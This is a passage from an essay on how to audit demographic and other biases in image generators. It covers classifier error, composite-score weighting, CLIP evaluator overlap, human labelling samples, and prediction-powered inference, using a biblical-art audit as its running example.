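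An old detector may also be less accurate on images from newer generators. *EPIC* (2026) warns that GenEval's fixed set of networks can fail to recognise what the latest generators draw. GPT-5.5 reviewed images that GenEval had marked wrong and judged some of them correct, including in the counting category, though GPT-5.5 can also be wrong. If a detector misses more in newer generators' images, it will rank those generators too low.

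### Hidden weights in an overall score

In an unweighted average of several scores, the scores on which the generators differ most have the most influence on the ranking. If the generators differ by 0.30 on one score and by only 0.02 on another, the first will largely determine the order.

Dividing by the largest observed value leaves these weights to chance. Suppose an audit averages two scores, the gap in the number of people divided by the largest number in any picture, and the difference in sentiment. Generator X is 1.5 people and 0.15 sentiment points away from the paintings, and generator Y is 2.2 people and 0.10 points away. Lower scores are better:

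| Largest number of people in any picture | Overall score of X | Overall score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.122 | 0.119 | Y |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.160 | X |

The most crowded picture might come from a third generator, and its count might be wrong. A few false boxes in that picture could then determine whether X or Y ranks higher, even though neither generator has changed.

Counting each of the biblical audit's six scores once also gives extra weight to the person detector's errors, because four of the scores (people, females, males and age groups) depend on it. If the detector misses one disciple, that error can affect three of them.

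The stories also have unequal influence. The generators' overall scores differ by up to 0.120 on the Last Supper but by only 0.019 on Babel, so the Last Supper can separate them about six times as much in the final average. Sentiment contributes little to the Last Supper spread, since the generators' sentiment scores for that story differ by no more than 0.025. The final ranking therefore depends heavily on how many people the detector finds in the Last Supper images.

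Dividing each score by its spread among the generators would remove some of these accidents. But a score that barely varies between generators would then count as much as one that varies widely, so the auditor would still be choosing weights.

Some scores vary so much in scale across tasks that averaging them with anything else would be pointless. *SelfEval* (Rambhatla and Misra, 2023) reports values of Mutual Information Divergence, a measure of how well images match their prompts, that range from a few thousand below zero on one task to several quadrillion below zero on another.

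Some studies still average unlike scores. *FairImagen* (2025), which tests ways to make Stable Diffusion 3 fairer, averages a fairness score based on DeepFace's labels, a CLIP score for how well the image matches the prompt, and a visual quality score from a third network. The researchers also chose each method's settings to maximise this average on a small development set. The hidden weights in the average can therefore affect which version of each method is compared, as well as which method ranks first.

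### Evaluators that share parts with the generator

A classifier may favour a generator that contains part of the same network. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, use the text encoder from a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, as *ImaginE* (2021) describes, and auditors often use CLIP to evaluate the images. Lyu and colleagues used the same version for plain CLIP in their test.

Rambhatla and Misra tested the effect with two generators of similar design. One used the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, and the other used that of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a separately trained version of CLIP. They used each CLIP model to score how well both generators' images matched their prompts. On all three sets of prompts, each generator scored higher than the other when the evaluator was the model whose text encoder that generator used. They suggest that the images may retain traces of the encoder that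 guided them, and that the matching evaluator gives higher scores to images with those traces.

They found another reversal when they calculated Mutual Information Divergence with two versions of CLIP. This is weaker evidence of favouritism, because they mark lower values as better in their table but treat higher values as better in their text. The order changes either way, but the evaluator favours a related model only if higher values are better.

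Both tests used the same two generators, so other differences between those generators may have contributed. Other results in the paper suggest that any favouritism is not enough to make generators that share CLIP's text encoder win most of the time. Rambhatla and Misra also compared generators that used this encoder with generators that used T5, a language model unrelated to CLIP. In ten comparisons, covering two pairs of generators on five tasks, CLIP's score favoured the T5 generator seven times and agreed with people's preference eight times.

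An evaluator can also misrank generators badly without such an obvious connection. For one of these pairs, people comparing pictures meant to show a certain number of objects preferred the T5 generator by 140 votes to 11. But VPEval, an automated method that combines vision networks with a language model, gave the T5 generator 18.9 and the CLIP generator 64.7.

Rambhatla and Misra avoid using an outside evaluator. They give the generator real images and test whether it assigns the highest probability to the correct caption. The results also matched human judgments in eight of the ten comparisons. This method measures how well a generator connects text with images, but it can't replace an audit of the generated images because it doesn't examine them.

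None of these tests covers gender labels. A generator guided by CLIP's text encoder might draw women in a way that is especially easy for CLIP to recognise. If so, CLIP would make fewer errors on that generator's images than on paintings or another generator's images. Seshadri and colleagues used a different text model to match training captions with prompts, to avoid bringing in biases from Stable Diffusion's encoder, but they still used CLIP to label gender.

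Later studies still use the same version of CLIP. *LightFair* (2025), which makes Stable Diffusion fairer by adjusting text encoders, uses ViT-L/14 to measure how well images match their prompts and how far they have changed from the original output. Its score for visual appeal also comes from a CLIP-based network. Agreement among these three scores is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among scores from three unrelated networks.

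The biblical audit doesn't have this problem, because none of its networks is CLIP. Adding a CLIP score would introduce it, because CV and RW are versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, which use CLIP's text encoder.

### Differences large enough to survive

Classifier errors often leave a ranking mostly intact. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), people and Google's Gemini judged whether images met the requirements of their prompts. Their rankings of the generators had a rank correlation of 0.96 and the same top three in the same order. *KnowVis* (2026) corrected an automated judge's errors on 50 images from five recent generators. Nano Banana 2 stayed first and the bottom two kept their places, but Seedream 5.0 Lite and Qwen Image 2.0 swapped second and third place.

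Both studies compare generators only with one another, so they provide little evidence about comparisons with paintings. Classifiers also make fewer errors on easy pictures. *Embedding Arithmetic* reports that CLIP and FairFace made no gender errors on a set of portraits from the generator FLUX, while DeepFace was 95.7 per cent accurate. Replacing CLIP with FairFace couldn't change a ranking by gender on such portraits.

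Some differences are too large for any plausible error to reverse. In the biblical audit's Last Suppers, the detector found an average of 0.11 people in DALL·E 2's pictures and 2.2 in those of NS, the next lowest. If the two generators had actually drawn the same number of people, the detector would have had to be 20 times as likely to detect a person in NS's pictures as in DALL·E 2's.

The overall result of *Newer Is Not Fairer*, that 76.4 per cent of labels were male, also holds despite classifier errors. The researcher agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 images, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 87 to 99 per cent for the true agreement rate. Even at 87 per cent agreement, there would still be a clear male majority.

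The same check isn't enough to confirm the study's more surprising finding, that men made up 57.6 per cent of the images for occupations in which most workers are women, such as nurse and librarian. If DeepFace labelled women as male in 13 per cent of these images and made no other errors, the true share of men would be about 45 per cent. Even an 8 per cent error of this kind would remove the male majority. The majority would remain at the observed error rate of 4 per cent, but the researchers would need to check many more images of these occupations to be confident that most showed men.

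The comparisons between generators are even more vulnerable to classifier errors. The male shares were 77.0 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3 for version 2.1, 81.0 for SDXL and 70.1 for SD 3. The researchers treat the first two as indistinguishable and the other differences as statistically significant, but their tests account only for chance variation in the images. The gap between SDXL and version 1.5 would disappear if DeepFace mislabelled four more women as men per 100 images from SDXL than per 100 from version 1.5.

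The fifty checked images include only about twelve per generator. Even if DeepFace had labelled all twelve correctly, its true error rate for that generator could be as high as 24 per cent. The check therefore can't rule out that differences in error explain a gap of 4 points, or even the 11 points between SDXL and SD 3. It mainly supports the claim that the four generators together draw too many men, but the claim in the paper's title depends on these comparisons between generations.

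The ranking also depends on the measure. SD 3, the newest generator, is the most balanced of the four by male share. From the same labels, the researchers also calculated a stereotype score, the average distance from 50 per cent across occupations. On this measure the oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, did slightly better than SD 3, with a score of 28.9 against 29.1. With 100 images per occupation, an occupation with a true even split would score about 4 on average by chance, instead of 0. SD 3 had more occupations close to an even split than 1.5, so this inflation probably raised its score more, which alone could explain the difference of 0.2.

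## Checks to make before trusting an audit

An auditor can use six checks to catch most of the errors described so far. The table lists the checks in the order an auditor would make them.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Define the property | A label that measures the wrong thing | Wrong labels |
| Label a random sample from every source | Mistakes hidden in the totals | Mistakes that the human labellers share |
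| Make a confusion matrix for each source | Differential error | Differences between stories or prompts within a source |
| Correct the estimates | Average error in a count or share | Wrong labels on single pictures |
| Attach intervals to scores and ranks | Differences due to chance | Systematic error that nobody measured |
| Repeat with another classifier and other artworks | Results that depend on one network or one set of paintings | Mistakes that both networks make |

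The auditor should settle the definition and the sample before seeing any ranking, so that a favourite generator can't influence either.

### Defining the property

The auditor first turns the property into a question that people can answer from the picture alone, such as "How many human figures have a visible head, not counting angels and statues?" Two people can then answer the question for about 50 pictures, and if their answers often differ, the auditor rewrites the question.

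If annotators have no clear labelling rule, a difference in definition can look like a classifier error. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to label the people in a public collection of captioned images, and had two annotators check 648 of the labels. When the classifier chose "man" or "woman", the annotators never chose the opposite label. Some disagreements were over "mixed", the label for a box containing both men and women, because the annotators applied a stricter rule to small people in the background.

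The auditor should also decide how large a difference would matter. If one extra person in a Last Supper wouldn't change anyone's opinion of a generator, the auditor needn't pay for labels precise enough to detect it.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The validation sample has to include whole pictures, because a person the detector missed has no box to check. An annotator working with Girrbach and colleagues checked 200 whole images and found the boxes correct in 82.5 per cent. Another 10 per cent had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5 per cent the detector had missed at least one person. With 200 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 82.5 per cent figure extends about 5 points either way.

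The number of labels needed for a given margin is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate and d is the margin, both as fractions.

| Expected error rate | Labels for a margin of 5 points | Labels for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 139 | 3,458 |
| 20% | 246 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 385 | 9,604 |

An auditor who has no estimate of the error rate should plan for 385 labels per source, or 3,465 for nine generators. Labelling time depends on the pictures. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked 19 volunteers for their first impression of the race of 300 generated faces each, which took about 15 minutes, or three seconds a face. At that speed, two people could each label all 3,465 figures in about three hours. If every figure took 15 seconds, as a half-hidden disciple might, the two would need 29 hours in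 total, which would cost less than €600 at an assumed wage of €20 an hour.

A 5-point margin of error is small enough to identify a bad classifier but too large to rank similar generators. If two error rates are each known to within 5 points, the difference between them is known only to within about 7. Confirming the 4-point gap in male share between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 would require a far larger sample.

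Rare classes also raise the cost. Measuring recall for women within 5 points can take 385 women, and if women are a tenth of the figures, the auditor would have to label about 3,850 figures to find them. A cheaper design draws equal numbers from the figures that the classifier labelled "woman" and those it labelled "man". The auditor then weights the results by how common each label is:

true share = measured share × share of "woman" labels that are right + (1 − measured share) × share of "man" labels that are wrong

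If 14 per cent of the labels are "woman", 68 per cent of those are right, and 0.6 per cent of the "man" labels are wrong, the true share of women is about 10 per cent.

Figures in the same picture, like paintings from one tradition, are not fully independent evidence. If an auditor labels all 13 figures in each picture and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the audit needs 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2 times as many labels as it would if the errors were independent. Labeling one or two figures in each of many pictures is more efficient, but figures from crowded scenes then need more weight because each had a smaller chance of selection.

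Labellers shouldn't see the classifier's answer, since people tend to approve a plausible label. The auditor should expect to discard some answers. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) collected 5,400 responses from crowd workers about whether generated historical scenes contained anachronisms, such as a laptop in the 1930s. They kept 2,040 responses after removing those from people who failed control questions.

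The reference set in the biblical audit is small enough to label by hand without sampling. Makimei and colleagues used 25 paintings, in which the detector found 97 figures. Even including the figures it missed, two people could label them all in a day or so if they left out the tiny workers on Bruegel's tower. This would remove classifier error from the reference set, but there would still be uncertainty from having only five paintings per story.

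When the paintings are labelled by hand and the network classifies only the generated images, its errors can no longer cancel out in the comparison, so the auditor also has to correct the figures for the generated images.

### Cheaper substitutes for human labels

Some researchers avoid labelling by generating pictures whose correct labels they already know. Wei and colleagues used FairFace to label 56,000 faces from eight generators. Their prompts asked for a portrait of "a person", usually with an emotion such as "sad". To test FairFace, they generated other faces from prompts that named the attributes, such as "a photorealistic portrait of a young Asian female", and treated the prompt as the correct answer. They tested 4,000 such faces for each of six emotions. FairFace recognised at least 97 per cent of the women and almost all the men.

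Faces from prompts that name a gender may be easier to classify than the ones in the audit. Such prompts push the generator towards clear signs of gender, such as long hair or a beard, while "a person" leaves more room for ambiguous faces. Suppose a classifier is right about 99 per cent of clear faces and 70 per cent of ambiguous ones. If 5 per cent of the test faces and 30 per cent of the audited faces are ambiguous, its error rate is about 2.5 per cent in the test and 9.7 per cent in the audit. Hand-labelling a few hundred faces from the neutral prompts would show whether the classifier makes more errors on them. The volunteers in the study labelled only race, and only on faces from prompts that named it.

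The audit also excluded faces that are hard to see. Wei and colleagues replaced every picture in which their software found no face, including 29 per cent of the "fearful" pictures from the generator Wan2.1. Many of the fearful people had covered their faces with their hands. They also replaced cartoons and other pictures that didn't look like photographs. The audit is therefore of little use for biblical art, where faces are painted and grieving figures often hide theirs.

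*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, from October 2026, uses the same method for groups of two to four people. FairFace and CLIP labelled race correctly for about 95 per cent of the faces, and DeepFace for 88 per cent. But everyone in a group had the same race and gender, so if a crop included part of a neighbour's face, the classifier could label the wrong person and still give the correct label. The same mistake would produce a wrong label in a mixed group.

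The study also tested its main conclusion without a classifier. People compared pairs of pictures and chose the one with more diverse people, and about 90 per cent of their judgments favoured the study's own method over each alternative. Asking people the audit's question directly is a good way to confirm the direction of a large difference, but it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

Another substitute is to check one classifier against a second. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić generated 30,000 pictures of people in periods from the seventeenth century to the present, and used FairFace to label gender and race. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, DeepFace gave the same gender 95.9 per cent of the time and the same race 90.8 per cent. At least one of the two classifiers was therefore wrong about gender in 4.1 per cent of the sample, and both could have been wrong in any number of the pictures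 where they agreed.

The two classifiers may well share errors, because both learned from photographs, while most of the seventeenth-century pictures looked like paintings or engravings. An overall agreement figure can also hide lower agreement in one period. If the seventeenth-century pictures were a tenth of the sample, agreement of 80 per cent on them and 97.7 per cent on the rest would still average 95.9 per cent.

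Pictures that several models label the same way also tend to be easy ones. Girrbach and colleagues trained their gender classifier mostly on boxes that three vision-language models had labelled identically. It was 97.2 per cent accurate on other boxes chosen by the same method, but 95 and 90 per cent accurate on two collections labelled by people. They suspect that the 90 per cent figure is partly due to wrong human labels.

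Prompts and second classifiers are useful for rejecting a bad classifier early. Neither can replace human labels on the audited pictures.

### Confusion matrices and controlled edits

Using the labels, the auditor makes one confusion matrix for each generator and one for the paintings, then compares their error rates.

Wei and colleagues misread a difference in recall between prompts. FairFace recognised 70 per cent of White faces when the prompt asked for a happy person and 80 per cent when it asked for a disgusted one. They conclude that the classifier doesn't inflate the number of White faces under negative emotions, but higher recall under "disgusted" would inflate it. If 80 per cent of the faces were really White under both prompts, and FairFace never labelled anyone else White, the measured shares would be 56 and 64 per cent. Part of the difference in recall may come from generators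 that didn't follow the prompt. Some of the shifts in the study are probably too large for classifier error to explain, but it could explain a shift of 8 points.

A matrix for each generator still averages over the stories, although the gender network seems to have made opposite errors on the Last Supper and on Moses. Separate matrices for all 45 combinations of generator and story would need 385 labels each, or 17,325 in total. Spreading each generator's sample of 385 evenly over the five stories gives 77 figures per story and a margin of error of about 11 points, which is enough to notice a story on which the classifier fails badly.

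A confusion matrix doesn't explain why a classifier makes its errors, so the auditor can also change one feature of a picture and run the classifier again. If a disciple's label switches from "man" to "woman" when only his hair is made longer, the classifier relies on hair. The auditor should also make a placebo edit, such as an equally large change to a curtain, to check whether any alteration would have had the same effect.

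*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows why the placebo matters. Xu lightened or darkened only the skin in pictures to test four networks that score image quality. One of them, LAION-Aesthetics, gave higher scores to darker skin on 54 generated pictures. On 210 photographs of real faces, it favored lighter skin, but the preference was 6.5 times smaller. The main effect on the photographs was that the original scored near the top and changes in either direction lowered the score. The placebo, which changed the brightness of everything except the skin, lowered the score by about as much.

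An auditor who had tested only generated pictures would have reported a strong preference for dark skin, so anyone comparing generators with painters should make the edits to both paintings and generated images. Xu concludes that editing can isolate skin tone but not body shape, because stretching a torso distorts the picture.

An image generator used to make the edits can also change things it wasn't asked to change. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 84 portraits to three AI editors with instructions such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour, but according to two vision-language models, 62 to 71 per cent of the results had lighter skin. People who rated 500 of the same pictures saw only about a third as much lightening on average. An auditor who asks an AI editor to put a man in a robe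 should still have someone check that nothing else has changed.

An audit that uses controlled edits still needs the confusion matrix, because the edits can show that a missing beard leads to errors but not how many of the disciples in a generator's images lack one.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula and CLEAM correct a result by using the classifier's error rates. Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the average difference between human and machine labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for studies with many machine labels and few human ones, and it requires no assumptions about how the machine works. *PERRY* (2025) sets out the version for an average:

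estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

Here f(x) is the machine's label for picture x, and y is the human label. The first term is the average machine label over the N pictures without human labels. The second is the average of y − f(x) over the n pictures that people labelled.

Suppose a generator has produced 1,100 images of the Last Supper. Annotators count the figures in a random 100 of them, and their counts are on average 2.1 higher than the detector's for the same images. The detector finds an average of 9.2 figures in the other 1,000, so the corrected average is 9.2 + 2.1 = 11.3 figures.

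The standard error depends on how much the differences vary:

standard error = √(s²/N + d²/n)

If the standard deviation is 2.8 for the detector's counts (s) and 1.2 for the differences (d), the standard error is 0.15 and the 95 per cent interval is 11.3 ± 0.3. If the human counts have a standard deviation of 3.0, the 100 human labels alone would give an interval of ± 0.6. Narrowing that to ± 0.3 without the machine labels would take about 300 more human labels.

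This gain depends on the detector's counts rising and falling with the human ones. If the two were unrelated, the interval would widen to about ± 0.8, which is wider than if we ignored the detector. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the machine labels in both parts of the formula by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and 0 leaves only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the machine is biased.

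The weight matters most when the classifier is poor and the class is rare. In the earlier example of a correction for paintings, a classifier labelled 1,000 figures and people labelled another 200, of whom 20 were women. Assuming the 200 were a random sample of the same paintings' figures, these are the standard errors for the share of women:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.4 |
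| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | 3.3 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 2.0 |

The classifier adds almost nothing here, so the auditor might as well report the human labels. But with the lower error rates assumed for generated images, the best weight would reduce the standard error from 2.1 to 1.5 points, as much as doubling the number of human labels would. The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the labelled figures aren't a random sample, for example if the auditor deliberately looked for extra women.

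Prediction-powered inference needs a random labelled sample from the same source as the other pictures, so each generator needs its own. The auditor also can't reuse pictures that helped to train the classifier or choose its threshold, because its errors on those are likely to be unusually small. The usual confidence interval is unreliable when the labelled sample contains only a handful of pictures in the class in question. The method corrects the classifier's results towards the labellers' answers, so it can't fix a badly defined property.

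The formula also works when an audit compares every generated picture with every painting, as the biblical audit does. Once people have labelled the paintings, each generated picture has one average distance from them. The auditor can calculate that distance from the human count and again from the machine count, then apply the formula to the two distances.

The portrait study provides real numbers to try it on. Seo and colleagues had the two vision-language models score how well all 5,040 edits followed the instructions, from 1 to 5, and had people score a sample of 500. The last column applies the formula to their published averages:

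| Editor | Models, all pictures | Models, sample | People, sample | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Edit | 4.65 | 4.60 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 4.58 | 4.63 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.85 | 3.90 | 2.97 | 2.92 |

On the sample, the models rated FLUX.2-dev slightly above Qwen-Edit, but people clearly preferred Qwen-Edit. The models overrated FLUX.2-dev by 0.77 points and Qwen-Edit by 0.48. Correcting for this turns an apparent near tie into a 0.36-point lead for Qwen-Edit.

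### Intervals for scores and ranks

An audit should report an interval for each generator's rank as well as its score. To estimate the rank intervals, the auditor can draw new sets of generated pictures, human labels and paintings at random from the originals, allowing repeats, then recalculate the corrected scores and the ranking. After a thousand rounds, the auditor reports the range of ranks that each generator usually occupied. Each round should use the same draw of paintings for every generator, as the audit did. With only five paintings per story, the ranges will probably still be too narrow.

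The range of ranks a model might hold can be wide. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. In October 2026, the model at the top of Arena's mathematics ranking could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

Sargent and colleagues narrow these ranges with prediction-powered inference, using a language model to predict which answer people would prefer. In simulations, this cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53 per cent. They also prove that evaluators must keep choosing some comparisons at random if the predictions are imperfect.

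*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the method to search engines, using a language model to judge whether results were relevant. Adding the model's judgments on 60,000 searches to 30 human-labelled ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as labelling 19 more searches by hand would have. Using 3,000 searches instead of 60,000 worked nearly as well. In another test, 100 human labels, which took two hours, were enough to rank three versions of a shopping search engine, and a trial with customers confirmed the order. The language model's judgments alone couldn't distinguish the three versions.

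Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, rank a new language model without collecting human labels for its answers. They use machine comparisons of those answers, along with past human comparisons of older models. They show that more machine comparisons can't remove the uncertainty left by the human ones. They also assume that each machine judge has the same biases on new answers as on old ones with similar features. This assumption would be risky for image generators, because a detector's errors can change with a new style of picture.

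All three studies concern language models. Their formulas also apply to image audits, but the savings may be larger or smaller, depending on how closely the classifier's outputs track human labels.

### Another classifier and other paintings

The auditor then repeats the audit with a second classifier, preferably one with a different design and training images. If the corrected rankings disagree by more than their intervals allow, something is wrong with a sample or a correction. If only the uncorrected rankings disagree, the disagreement shows how much the choice of classifier mattered.

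The auditor can also test whether the result depends on the choice of paintings by leaving out one painting at a time, then replacing the whole set with works from another tradition, such as icons.

More paintings would also narrow the intervals. The number of people detected in each of the five Babel paintings had a standard deviation of 2.70. If that spread is typical, estimating the average to within one person would take about 30 paintings. Labelling that many is far less work than labelling thousands of generated pictures, so a larger reference set for this story would be a good use of the labellers' time.

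### Reporting the checks

Readers can judge an audit only if they know which checks the auditor made. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form, called a THUMB card, for audits of gender bias. It has five fields: where people will use the generator, how bias might appear in its pictures, an example of the harm, the harms the audit will look for, and the measurements it will use.

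The cards follow the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. Images for police investigations are high risk and call for several kinds of measurement and detailed records. Educational and creative images are minimal risk, so an audit of biblical art could probably be lighter. The cards also treat harm as a hypothesis, so an uneven share of men and women isn't proof of harm by itself.

Luna and colleagues catalogue published measurements and give the source of the labels for each. Only two of the 28 methods that identify gender rely on people to do it. The card has five fields, but none is specifically for a classifier's error rates, so an auditor would have to add them to the description of the measurements. For a comparison with human art, the card should also list the artworks, the detection threshold, the number of pictures discarded from each source and the versions of all the networks.

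### Whether the checks cancel the savings

These checks require some labelling by hand, which people use classifiers to avoid, but a large audit needs labels for only a small share of its pictures. The audit of 3.2 million pictures of everyday activities used five generators, so labelling 385 pictures from each would cover 0.06 per cent of the total. The auditor can also use the labels to test any later classifier.

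The objection is much stronger for the biblical audit, which has 7,116 pictures, or about 790 per generator. Because the sample would be such a large share of the whole, 259 pictures per generator are enough for a margin of 5 points. That is still 2,331 pictures, a third of the total, and labelling them at a minute each would take one person 39 hours. Labelling all 7,116 would take 119 hours and leave no classifier error to correct. A quicker compromise is to label 100 pictures per generator in 15 hours and use prediction-powered inference, accepting wider intervals.

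Labelling everything by hand makes sense when the collection is small or when the best weight for the machine labels is close to zero. It may also be the best option when the generators are so close that only a very large sample could separate them, though the auditor can report a tie instead.

More labels won't help if people can't agree on the answer. Wei and colleagues merged the Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern categories because FairFace was much less accurate on photographs of Indian and Latino people than on the other groups. Their volunteers then correctly identified 89 to 97 per cent of the Asian, Black and White faces, but labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern. This suggests that a better classifier wouldn't have solved the problem. The merged category is easier to label, but auditors who use it can't tell whether a generator leaves out one of the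 three groups.

Sometimes the auditor should drop a measure altogether. In the biblical audit, the sentiment score is the strongest candidate. It changes with brightness and hardly separates pictures of lettering from pictures of a supper, and the surveyed viewers disagreed about sentiment even more than about gender or age.
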